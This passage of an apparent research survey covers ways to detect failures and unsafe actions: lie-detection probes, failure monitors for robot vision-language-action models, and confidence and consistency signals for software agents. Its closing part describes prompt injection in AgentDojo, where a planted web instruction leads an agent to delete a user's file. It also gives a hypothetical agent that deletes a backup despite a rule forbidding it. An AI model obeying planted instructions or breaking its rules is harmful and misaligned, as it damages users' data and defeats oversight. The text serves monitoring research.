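They then built a direction for knowledge without using any model-written lies. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, wrote the same denials as replies to both, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. This direction separated lies from identical honest replies on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. It may partly reflect the type of question, since a classifier that saw only the questions' text could tell the two sets apart 95% of the time. It also can't represent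 an intention to lie, because the experimenters wrote every denial used to build it.

A probe may even be detecting a property of the text rather than of the model that wrote it. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on the activations of a separate reader model as it processed the responses in RAGTruth. The probes detected unsupported statements with an AUROC of 0.894, or 0.859 when averaged over the three tasks. Response length explained little of this, since the AUROC was still 0.881 among responses of similar length. An operator can use such a probe on a commercial model whose activations are unavailable. It works because the reader model receives both the source text and the response, and can detect a mismatch between them. The probe couldn't detect a false denial of knowledge this way. If a model that can answer a question and one that can't both reply "I do not know the answer",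 the reader model's activations will be identical for both replies.

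## Robots driven by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a single neural network that takes camera images, a written instruction and the robot's current position, and outputs motor commands. OpenVLA is a language model with 7 billion parameters whose output tokens stand for small movements. Others, such as π0 and its successor π0.5, start from random numbers and refine them into a continuous movement. Each action usually consists of seven numbers, with three for position, three for orientation and one for the opening of the gripper (Valle, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*). Many VLAs plan a chunk of actions at once (up to 50 for π0). The robot carries out some or all of them, and the VLA then makes a new plan from new camera images.

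These robots are a useful test case because they must both perceive and act. If a robot fails to put a mug on a plate, it may have misjudged where the mug was, misunderstood the instruction or let the mug slip. The label usually doesn't distinguish these causes, because it records only whether the task succeeded. Even a success label can be misleading. Experts working with Valle and colleagues rated 908 runs that an automatic check had counted as successes, and many involved collisions, repeated drops or luck.

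### Probes trained on failed runs

*SAFE* (2025) introduced a probe, a small network that turns the VLA's last-layer activations into a failure score each time the VLA plans. The probe learns from both successful and failed runs. One version scores each step separately and adds up the scores so far, while the other uses an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory of earlier steps. The experimenters use successful runs to set an alarm threshold that changes over the course of a run.

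SAFE was tested on ten long simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, with three held out of the detector's training data, and on a second simulator with four tasks for each of two robots, with one held out. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four combinations of model and simulator, or fewer where a signal didn't apply.

| Signal | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 0.558 | 0.616 |
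| Mahalanobis distance | 0.803 | 0.675 |
| Spread of ten sampled actions | 0.713 | 0.708 |
| Agreement between overlapping plans | 0.742 | 0.737 |
| SAFE, summed scores | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 0.823 | 0.770 |

Token probability, the counterpart of softmax confidence, was barely better than chance on OpenVLA, with AUROCs of 0.503 and 0.538. One likely reason is that a robot can often grasp an object in several equally good ways, so spreading probability across movements doesn't mean it is about to fail. Mahalanobis distance worked on familiar tasks, but on the second simulator its AUROC fell from 0.884 on those tasks to 0.528 on unseen ones, while that of SAFE's summed version fell only from 0.895 to 0.848. The distance score dropped this much even though it also used failed runs, subtracting the distance to failures from the distance to successes.

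"Unseen" here means unseen by the detector. The VLAs tested on LIBERO had been fine-tuned on that benchmark, so the results don't show how well the detector works when a task is also new to the robot. The real-robot test comes closer to testing this, because the experimenters did no further fine-tuning. They collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks and held out three tasks at a time. The summed version of SAFE again had the highest AUROC.

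SAFE labels every step of a failed run as a failure during training, including steps before anything went wrong. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training on the highest failure score in each run. If a failed run scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and a successful one peaks at 0.3, training pushes 0.9 and 0.3 further apart without forcing the first two scores up. A second part of the training finds the sharpest rise in a failed run's score and pushes the average score after it above the average before it.

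The table compares balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. Random guessing scores 0.5. Each pair gives the result on seen tasks first, then on unseen tasks.

| Test | Mahalanobis distance | SAFE, summed scores | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, OpenVLA | 0.670 / 0.513 | 0.823 / 0.775 | 0.852 / 0.834 |
| LIBERO, π0 | 0.788 / 0.634 | 0.870 / 0.801 | 0.885 / 0.892 |
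| VLABench (simulated), π0.5 | 0.637 / 0.611 | 0.788 / 0.641 | 0.856 / 0.713 |
| Real robot, cubes | 0.683 / 0.681 | 0.992 / 0.797 | 0.966 / 0.914 |
| Real robot, kitchen | 0.779 / 0.630 | 0.784 / 0.878 | 0.968 / 0.972 |

The drop from 0.856 to 0.713 on VLABench shows that the better training method doesn't always remove the problem of new tasks. On LIBERO, alarms came close to the failure start times that a language model estimated from the videos.

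### Unfamiliar activations and changing plans

Failed runs can be expensive or dangerous to collect. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) does not need them and instead combines two signals. One is the Mahalanobis distance between the model's current last-layer activations and its activations on the fine-tuning data. The method computes this distance separately for each position in the action chunk and takes the largest value.

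The other is action-plan consistency. When a robot replans before finishing its old plan, the two plans overlap in time. Suppose the rest of the old plan puts the gripper at 3, 4, 5 and 6 centimetres, but the new plan puts it at 2, 1, 0 and −1. The differences are 1, 3, 5 and 7, or 4 on average. Dividing this average by the range of the new movement, 3 centimetres, gives 1.33. This makes the same disagreement count for more when the robot is moving slowly and precisely.

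Robots sometimes change plans for good reasons, so the detector smooths the score over time:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest disagreement

One disagreement of 1.33 raises the score from zero to 0.13, but ten in a row raise it to 0.87. The combined detector raises an alarm if either signal passes its threshold.

Seligmann and colleagues tested two VLAs on six real-robot tasks, with about 80 runs of each VLA on each task, and on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the conditions of LIBERO's tasks. On the real-robot tasks, combining plan consistency with Mahalanobis distance gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.86 to 1.00 with X-VLA, the smaller model, and 0.63 to 0.96 with π0.5. This measure depends on how often the robot fails, so it isn't comparable between tasks. The combination beat both of its components in only three of the twelve real-robot comparisons. With π0.5 on the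 kitchen task, plan consistency alone scored 0.99, Mahalanobis distance alone 0.62 and the combination 0.74.

The case for combining plan consistency with distance rests more on timing and on the kinds of failure each catches. Plan consistency works best when a failing robot becomes jerky, while distance works better when the robot keeps retrying the same movement. To measure timing, Seligmann and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that penalises late alarms and poor precision, so lower is better. On LIBERO-Plus with X-VLA, the combination scored 0.18, against 0.27 for consistency and 0.20 for distance. With π0.5, the combination (0.47) was no better than consistency alone (0.46). The method added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step. Seligmann and colleagues report no results on wholly new tasks, and computing the distance requires access to the fine-tuning data.

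### Falling behind schedule

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, train a linear probe on successful demonstrations to read how much of the task remains. The label needs no human judgement: it is 1 at the start of a demonstration, 0 at the end, and falls evenly in between. At runtime the monitor compares this reading with the normal schedule:

score = remaining task read by the probe − (1 − t / average successful length)

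If successful runs take 100 steps on average, about 0.4 of the task should remain at step 60. A reading of 0.7 gives a score of 0.3, so the robot is behind.

The simulated test used 600 runs, half of them failures, across six tasks. The probe's AUROC was 0.788 for separating failed moments from normal ones and 0.909 for separating failed runs from successful ones. When the experimenters trained the probe on three tasks and tested it on the other three, repeating this for all 20 possible splits, the figures were 0.794 and 0.900. The robot had been fine-tuned on all the tasks, so the held-out tasks were new only to the probe.

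On a real arm, with 20 runs on each of six tasks, the probe's AUROC for individual moments was 0.78 overall and 0.81 on unseen tasks. These figures are less reliable than the simulated ones. The simple average of the six per-task results behind the overall figure is only 0.72, compared with 0.76 for a competing method that models the density of the activations. On pouring coffee beans, the probe scored 0.26 when its training included the task and 0.84 when it didn't, which suggests that a result from 20 runs can be very noisy.

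The alarms also tended to come late. This table gives the share of simulated failures that had been detected by each point in a run, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Monitor | 25% of run | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, summed scores | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, LSTM | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |

### Watching the robot on video

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which splits failures into two kinds and uses a different monitor for each. To detect erratic behaviour, a method called STAC samples many possible plans at each step and measures how much their distribution has changed since the previous step. To detect robots that move consistently but make no progress, Sentinel shows a video of the run to a vision-language model and asks whether the task is advancing. Agia argues that the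 slower video check is acceptable because a stalled robot rarely needs immediate intervention.

Sentinel needs only successful runs and a description of the task, and it detected over 97% of failures on simulated and real tasks such as closing a box and tucking in a chair. However, those robots used diffusion policies, which are much smaller than VLAs and can generate many plans quickly. STAC's results on VLAs vary widely. *SAFE* tested STAC with ten samples instead of the usual 256 and reports an AUROC on unseen LIBERO tasks of 0.853 for one version of π0 and 0.479 for another. In the simulated tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, STAC scored 0.477.

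Monitoring a robot through video is also harder than using a probe. Park and colleagues tested a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters as a monitor for OpenVLA. It had a balanced accuracy of 0.712 and took 2.3 seconds per step, while the probe Hide-and-Seek had a balanced accuracy of 0.843 and took a thousandth of a second per step.

### Detecting failure or counting steps

A successful run usually ends when the robot finishes, while a failing robot may keep trying until time runs out. A monitor can therefore score well just by measuring how long the run has lasted. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) ran two VLAs on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, and all 262 failures were timeouts at step 220. Counting steps gave an AUROC of 1.000. A monitor that measured how long the arm had gone without moving much scored 0.979 on whole runs, but only 0.637 on an early part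 of each run.

Several of the monitors described above could benefit from this shortcut. SAFE's summed score can never fall, so longer runs tend to score higher. The progress score also rises with time if the probe's reading stays the same. At step 150 of a task that normally takes 100 steps, the score is 0.5 even if the probe's estimate of the remaining work is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not include a step counter among their baselines. SAFE does seem to capture some information beyond elapsed time, because Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that their versions of it still beat chance early in runs on all three test sets, though each set had only three base tasks.

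Li, Tan and colleagues (*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, 2026) controlled for length by comparing only the first five planning steps of 500 simulated runs, 51 of which failed. Plan consistency had an AUROC of 0.524, and disagreement between actions planned from altered images had 0.512. Disagreement between actions planned from four wordings of the instruction did slightly better, at 0.600. The other signals became informative from about the eighth step, and by the twelfth, plan consistency outperformed disagreement between wordings. The setup was hard for plan consistency because the robot carried out each plan in full, so its plans never overlapped and the experimenters had to compare the last action of one plan with the first action of the next.

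An alarm may come too late to save a run. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored the simulator to saved moments in each run and tried either continuing from there or releasing the object and backing away before continuing. Of 66 failed runs by one VLA, only 14 had a saved moment from which continuing had at least an even chance of success, and 33 had one from which backing away first did. The last such moment was typically step 44 for continuing and step 64 for backing away. The monitor that watched for lack of movement raised its alarms at step 133 on average.

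Stopping a failing run early still saves time, but false alarms can waste more time than it saves. In the same test, 13.7% of runs failed, and the monitor caught 88% of those. Over 100 runs, stopping them early would save about as much time as 1.1 resets of the robot. The monitor also raised false alarms on 7.25% of the successful runs, and stopping those would lose about as much time as 7.8 resets. Both time estimates rest on assumptions and leave out damage, so an early alarm would be worth much more if a failing robot might break something.

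Thresholds also transferred poorly to new tasks. A version of SAFE set for a 5% false-alarm rate raised false alarms on 26.5% of successful runs in held-out tasks. When Li and colleagues applied a threshold for wording disagreement from one set of LIBERO tasks to another, it flagged 39% of planning steps instead of the intended 10%.

### Smooth movement towards the wrong goal

A robot that misunderstands its instruction may carry out the wrong task competently. Its plans then agree with each other and its activations look familiar, so both halves of VLA-FAIL may miss the mistake. Seligmann and colleagues list ignored instructions and confident stopping among the failures their method can miss. A progress probe should detect a robot that stops early, but it might indicate normal progress if the robot neatly puts the wrong object in the bowl.

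Misunderstanding an instruction is a realistic risk for these robots. When Li and colleagues reworded OpenVLA's instructions, its success rate on one set of tasks fell from 85.6% to 47.6%. Some rewordings may have changed the task, but the drop was similar when they counted only rewordings that a person judged equivalent. The model's confidence hardly reflected the difference. Given the original instruction and three rewordings, it was most confident in the action from the original 37% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

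Newer VLAs can have the opposite problem. Li and colleagues tested how much robots' success depended on the instruction by giving them the instruction for a different task in the same scene. The success of π0.5 and an improved OpenVLA depended entirely on the instruction in only one of four sets of tasks. In the others, the scene often indicated what to do, so a robot could succeed while largely ignoring the instruction. If a user asked for something unusual in a familiar scene, the robot might smoothly do the usual task instead.

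Detecting that error requires comparing the instruction with what the robot is doing. Sentinel's video model can do this because it receives the task description separately from the robot's interpretation of it. A probe trained on failed runs might also learn to recognise a misunderstanding, but only if the VLA's activations differ when it misinterprets an instruction. Some physical accidents produce no such difference. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that their probe performed poorly with coffee beans because a few can spill during a normal pouring movement and take up only a small part of the camera image.

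## Predicting that an agent will fail its task

Agents that work entirely in software, such as those that research questions, repair code or change customers' bookings, can also go wrong long before a task ends. Probes can flag some individual faulty tool calls, but a run can fail even when each call looks reasonable. Operators therefore want a score for the whole run, early enough that they can step in.

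### Why a run is harder to score than an answer

Small error rates at each step compound over a long run, much as token probabilities multiply over a long answer. But agents repair some of their mistakes, and their steps aren't independent, so multiplying the confidence at each step doesn't give the agent's chance of completing the task.

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can give the wrong probability that the whole task succeeds, even when the confidence at each step is well calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a single coin flip. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed if the coin lands heads. A confidence of 50% at each step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying gives 25%, but the task succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the 50% confidences are still calibrated,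 but the task never succeeds. In ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household tasks, Lin and colleagues found that steps were more likely to succeed when all the earlier ones had, so multiplying the steps' success rates made the agents look less reliable than they were.

Tools and users add uncertainty from outside the model. A search may return an outdated page, or a customer may give the wrong date. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) used an agent's token probabilities to measure how unpredictable a simulated customer's messages were. The results differed markedly from the probabilities of the language model that wrote the messages, so an agent's token probabilities are a poor guide to what its users will do.

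Individual steps also have no clear label. A search that finds nothing may be wasted effort, or it may rule out a false lead. Experimenters can count a step as right if it meets its immediate goal, but an agent can meet every such goal and still fail its task. They can instead count a step as right if the agent could still succeed afterwards, but nobody can observe that during the run. Of 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed, only four grade every turn.

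### Combining the steps

Step-level uncertainty is the uncertainty about one step, given everything before it. Trajectory-level uncertainty covers the whole run. If entropy is the measure, it is a sum:

U(run) = U(request) + sum over all steps of [U(action, given the history) + U(response, given the action)]

Most methods combine only the uncertainties of the agent's actions and leave out those of the responses from the user or tool. A plain sum grows with the number of steps, so methods commonly use the mean, the maximum or the value at the last step. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) defines the same three rules for stated confidence, with the lowest confidence replacing the maximum uncertainty.

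The table applies them to three invented runs of an agent that books a flight in five steps. Uncertainty here is 1 minus the agent's stated confidence.

| Run | Uncertainty at each step | Mean | Maximum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unsure of the date, then asks the customer | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B: mildly unsure throughout | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
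| C: confident until the payment fails | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Run A is the most suspicious by the maximum, run B by the mean, and run C by the last step. At a threshold of 0.5, the maximum flags A and C, the last step flags only C, and the mean flags none of them. If the customer's answer settled the date in run A, flagging that run by its maximum is a false alarm, because the agent had already resolved the doubt.

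Oh and colleagues tested stated confidence and two scores based on token probabilities, each averaged over a whole run, on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Across two models and two domains, the AUROCs for predicting failure were between 0.47 and 0.69. Averaging may partly explain these weak results, because the last step can be much more informative than the rest of the run.

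### Confidence that becomes useful at the end

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests when an agent's confidence begins to predict failure. The researchers gave five open-weight models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, a search engine and a web page reader. The agents worked on 200 questions from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, 289 from its Chinese counterpart, and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Each model tried each question eight times, for a total of nearly 26,000 runs of up to 80 tool calls each. The agents stated their confidence at every step, and the researchers also computed perplexity and three other scores from the token probabilities.

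An agent's stated confidence at its last step predicted failure with a mean AUROC of 0.85 over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, ranging from 0.74 to 0.92. The average of its stated confidence over the run had a mean AUROC of 0.71, and the lowest value had 0.69.

Li and colleagues tested how early the signals could predict failure. They took runs of at least 11 steps, cut them off at each tenth of their length and scored only what had happened up to that point. No signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60 halfway through the run, and all were still below 0.70 at 90%. The agents' average confidence at the halfway point was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

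Classifiers trained on all five signals did no better than stated confidence alone at any point in the run. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the current value raised the AUROC halfway through the run only from 0.60 to 0.62.

### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signals to path switching, in which an agent drops one line of search for another. In one task, the agent had to identify a school headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. The agent first searched twice for headmasters who had become ambassadors, with 70% and then 65% confidence. It switched to headmasters whose students had won a Nobel Prize (60%), and then to a search that combined the prize, the school and the ambassador (55%). It then opened the Wikipedia page of Francis L. Bartels, the right answer, with 85% confidence, and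 confirmed the answer in two more steps. An operator who stopped the agent whenever its confidence fell below 60% would have ended the run at the search that led to the answer.

The experimenters detected changes of approach from phrases such as "let me try a different approach", which appeared in 87% of BrowseComp runs and 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. The average BrowseComp run contained 8.5 switches. In the five steps before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15. Five steps after it, the correlation was 0.3 to 0.5. For one model on BrowseComp, confidence also became more predictive after the last switch among easy, medium and hard questions separately.

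This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run. An operator can't use the pattern directly, since nobody can tell at the time whether a switch is the last one.

The prompts may have contributed too. The main prompt asked how likely the current step was to find useful information, not whether the run would succeed. Two other prompts, tested on one model, asked about eventual success and produced the same late rise. But both asked about continuing along the current path, and neither asked the agent to allow for a later change of direction.

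Confidence was more useful halfway through coding tasks, where three of the models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78. Switches were rarer there, at about two per run. Li and colleagues suggest that a coding agent's early actions constrain its later ones because changes to files persist, while a web search makes no changes that would need to be undone.

### Warning signs in what the agent does

An agent's behaviour can warn of failure earlier than its confidence does. In a small test, Li and colleagues had a second language model read one agent's BrowseComp runs and look for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, this monitor had an AUROC of 0.680, compared with 0.560 for the agent's confidence. By the end, confidence was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.933 compared with 0.806 for the monitor.

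Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, combine behaviour and confidence in a method called relational uncertainty propagation. It treats each action, tool call and response as a point in a graph and links the current step to earlier ones that it repeats, continues or reacts to. Each link has a weight, w, which is larger for repetition than for simply coming next and shrinks with the number of steps in between. Leaving out a term for drifting away from the task, the risk that a step inherits from earlier steps with risks r is a weighted average:

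inherited risk = (w_1 × r_1 + … + w_n × r_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n)

Suppose an agent repeats a search that failed earlier. The failed search has a risk of 0.9 and a weight of 0.9, and the step just before the current one has a risk of 0.1 and a weight of 0.3. The inherited risk is the weighted average, (0.81 + 0.03)/1.2 = 0.70, even if the model's uncertainty about its current step is low. The method blends the inherited risk with a running average of past risk and adds the current step's uncertainty.

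Across three benchmarks, the method's average AUROC was between 0.577 and 0.861, depending on which of six models ran the agent. For each model, the method beat the best of five others by only 0.010 to 0.048, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of method. The links seem to carry information, since replacing them with random links lowered the AUROC for one model from 0.718 to 0.681.

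The scores also helped agents choose actions. Ma and colleagues sampled several possible actions at each step and took the one with the lowest risk score. With this method, one model succeeded on 21.3% of a set of command-line tasks, compared with 10.5% when the action was chosen from the samples at random.

### Agreement between repeated runs

An operator can also run the whole task several times and check whether the agent behaves the same way each time. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two documents. The agents could search ten supplied paragraphs, read them and answer, and each model tried every question ten times.

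Models were right 82% to 87% of the time when they took at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs, but only 41% to 65% of the time when they took four or more. Some of this gap exists because hard questions cause both disagreement between runs and errors. After an adjustment for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy remained for three models but disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

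The best consistency measure for each model detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 for Claude, 0.69 for GPT-5, 0.71 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. Mehta then compared consistency with stated confidence on 100 of the questions, using five runs each and omitting Gemini.

| Model | Consistency across runs | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.651 | 0.522 |
| GPT-5 | 0.734 | 0.547 |
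| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.739 | 0.481 |

Here too, whether the runs still agreed at the second step was a poor predictor of the final outcome, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.60. Checking consistency also missed mistakes that the agent repeated across runs, as resampling does for single answers. In 61% of Claude's errors, the agent took at most two paths over the ten runs and its most common answer was wrong.

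Filtering by agreement worked much better than voting. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points over a single run. When three of the models answered only if all three runs agreed, their accuracy was 87% to 88%, which is 6 to 14 points above a single run. They still answered 54% to 62% of the questions. For Gemini, filtering raised accuracy by about 1 point.

### Why the two studies disagree

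The studies rank the two signals in opposite orders. On BrowseComp, Li and colleagues compared stated confidence with ten measures of variation over the eight runs. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.904 for one model and 0.915 for another, compared with 0.862 and 0.844 for the best of the ten measures.

The explanation with the most direct evidence is the type of task. On Humanity's Last Exam, with the same models and prompts, one measure of agreement in meaning scored higher than stated confidence, by 0.783 to 0.763 and by 0.822 to 0.744. Runs took 13.5 steps on average, compared with 31.6 on BrowseComp. An agent that has searched dozens of pages without finding anything has good evidence that it is failing. A HotpotQA agent searches a collection that contains the relevant paragraphs, and its runs take about five steps, so its errors may be misreadings that look like success to the model.

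The difference could also come from the models, because the two studies tested different ones and some models state nearly the same confidence every time. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found that the agent Gemma-4-31B stated complete confidence at 86% of its steps, so its stated confidence gives little basis for ranking its runs.

How the ratings were collected seems less likely to be the main cause. Mehta asked for a rating in a separate call after each run, while the agents in the deep-research study gave theirs as they worked. But when Li and colleagues asked one model for a rating in a separate call after every step, its ratings still rose sharply at the end.

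The prediction target may matter more. Mehta tested whether each signal could be used to predict that the most common answer was wrong. That target suits agreement, which describes all the runs together, better than a confidence rating for one run.

The HotpotQA comparison is also small. At the accuracies Mehta reports, 100 questions would contain only about 18 to 26 errors per model, so the gap of 0.13 for Claude could be chance, though the gap of 0.26 for Llama is harder to dismiss. The scoring also marked some right answers as wrong because of their wording. That would add noise to the results for both signals, so it can't easily explain why one did better. Nobody has yet run the same models on both kinds of task, so for now an operator has to test both signals on a sample of their own tasks.

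### Restarting or interrupting

A prediction of failure is useful only if acting on it improves the result. Li and colleagues compared two existing ways of responding to low confidence. The method from Zhang and colleagues interrupts the agent when its stated confidence falls below 80% and has it reflect and revise its next action. The other, BrowseConf-Neg, lets the agent finish. If the final confidence is below 90%, the agent starts again with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong.

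With similar numbers of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy for both models on all three benchmarks, and accuracy kept rising with each extra attempt. The two methods differ in more than timing, so some of the advantage may come from the fresh start or the note. Restarting suits web research because searches have no lasting effects, but it can't undo a payment or a sent email.

### Accurate predictions that don't prevent failures

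Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that interrupting an agent can do serious harm even when the failure predictor looks accurate. They trained a small language model as a critic on steps from HotpotQA and GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. Its AUROC was 0.94 on steps from held-out tasks. When the critic estimated at least a 60% chance of failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning, up to three times per run.

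On HotpotQA, every version of this lowered the success rate of the agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39%. The agent built on GLM-4.7 lost 0 to 4 points, and the one built on Qwen-3-8B lost 2 to 7. No version helped any agent on GAIA.

Whether interruption helps depends on three rates. Let p be the share of runs that fail without interruption, r the share of those that interruption rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils:

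change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Interrupting an agent raises its success rate only if its failure rate p is greater than d / (r + d), where r is the fraction of failures that interruption rescues and d is the fraction of successes it spoils. In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, and interruption rescued 12% of the failures and spoiled 56% of the successes. The threshold is 0.56/0.68, or 82%, so interruption should raise the success rate by 0.107 − 0.062, or 4.5 points. With the same r and d, interruption would lower the success rate of an agent that failed only 40% of the time by 29 points.

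The formula is only arithmetic, so its predictions depend on whether rates measured in a pilot stay the same later. On all 202 ALFWorld tasks, the best version gained 2.8 points for Qwen-3-8B, which supports the predicted direction. But this was the best of four versions for one of three agents, and the pilot's estimate of d is based on very few successful runs. Some of those runs might also have failed on a second attempt without any interruption.

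Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than how the agent responds to interruption, but their results only partly support this. They calculated that interrupting only the runs that would fail would raise success on HotpotQA by 4.0 to 7.7 points, including 4.0 for the MiniMax agent. That agent's 25.5-point loss therefore came from interrupting runs that would have succeeded. Since its success rate was 64% before the loss, at least 40% of those runs must have been interrupted.

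A critic with a good AUROC on single steps can still raise many false alarms over a whole task, because every step is another chance for one. A 5% false-alarm rate per step gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent steps. Interrupting the agent when the critic raised an alarm was also only slightly better than interrupting it at random. Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time without interruptions, 51% with the critic's interruptions and 49% with random ones at the same rate. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have gone straight to the right answer.

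Even the perfect critic's gain is modest, because many failing runs did not recover after being interrupted. Always choosing the better of two completed runs would have gained more, between 6.7 and 11.0 points, which is consistent with the advantage of restarting in web research.

### Predicting where help will work

An operator deciding whether to step in needs to know how much an intervention would improve the result, which Lin and colleagues distinguish from the risk of failure. Two runs can be equally likely to fail, but stopping an agent from emailing the wrong person helps more than stopping it from opening the wrong file, because the email is harder to reverse.

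*From Uncertainty to Action* measures that improvement directly. The experimenters took 1,864 runs by two agents on ALFWorld, on a simulated shop, and on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. They restarted each run from every step except the last, each time with one of four kinds of help: a prompt to reflect, a critic's feedback, an action from a stronger model, or advice based on past failures. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

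On AppWorld, the signals that best detected failing runs differed from those that best identified the steps where advice would help. P(True) was among the weakest failure detectors for one agent, but it most consistently identified useful steps for both agents. But within a typical failed run, its ranking of the steps had a correlation of only 0.15 with how much advice at each step helped. Giving advice at a random step of a successful run lowered the success rate by up to 14 points for one agent and 32 for the other.

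A monitor trained on these outcomes estimates the benefit of advice at each step and limits how many successful runs it disturbs. It improved results in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and timing, by 1 to 26 points and by 7.8 on average. In some cases the timing of the advice made little difference. One agent's success on ALFWorld rose from 52.5% to 71.1% when the monitor chose when to give advice during the run, and to 69.0% when every run got advice once. On AppWorld, giving advice in every run lowered the same agent's result by 9.9 points, while using the monitor raised it by about 1.

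The monitor needs measured outcomes for each new benchmark, agent and kind of help. An operator can collect them only where a program can restore the agent to an earlier step and check how the task ends. This is possible in a simulated shop but rarely with real customers.

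## Unsafe actions, and turning a score into an alarm

An agent can complete its task and still do something unsafe on the way, so a monitor that predicts task failure may miss the harm. Most of the signals described so far detect doubt or inconsistency, so they suit unsafe actions that are mistakes, where the agent tries to do the right thing and fails. But a model can also rate an unsafe action as the best next step.

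Three agents could each delete a file their user needed for a different reason, and the delete command might look the same in all three logs. The first agent misreads the file name in the request and deletes "budget-2026" instead of "budget-2025". The second opens a web page where somebody has planted an instruction to delete the file, and follows it. The third runs out of disk space halfway through a job and deletes a backup to make room, although its instructions forbid this and it would state the rule correctly if asked.

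### A misread name

The first deletion is an ordinary error, and several signals could reveal it. If the model was uncertain which of the two names to use, the token probabilities in the command will be low and repeated samples will differ. A second model might read the name correctly, and a few lines of code could compare the name in the command with the one in the request.

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) tested such signals in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* using AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which tool results can contain planted instructions. They ran three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, normally and under three kinds of attack, and counted a tool call as wrong if it didn't match the benchmark's reference call. The entropy of the call's tokens had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.82, and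 agreement among four sampled calls had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.75. A probe trained on normal runs had AUROCs of 0.43 to 0.73. It scored below entropy in all 12 comparisons, but only one gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Uncertainty is therefore a reasonable signal for wrong tool calls. However, the wrong calls in the attack conditions include both ordinary slips and calls that carried out the attacker's instruction, so these results don't show how well uncertainty detects the second kind.

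### An instruction planted in a web page

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. If the model treats such an instruction as legitimate, a command that carries it out can be as predictable as one the user wanted, so token probabilities don't show whether the instruction came from the user or the attacker.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured how firmly an agent is committed once it has read an injection. They replayed AgentDojo runs up to that moment and then let the agent continue several times from the same point. If p is the share of continuations from one starting point that obey the attacker, and p̄ is the average over all starting points, the share of the variation in outcomes that is already fixed is:

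share fixed = Var(p) / (p̄ × (1 − p̄))

The share is 1 if half the starting points always lead to obedience and half never do, and 0 if every starting point leads to obedience half the time.

For Qwen3-8B answering without written reasoning, the share was 0.91. In the banking tasks, starting points from runs that had obeyed the attacker led to obedience again 97% of the time on average, compared with 6% for the others. An operator who resampled a hijacked agent would therefore usually see it repeat the attacker's action.

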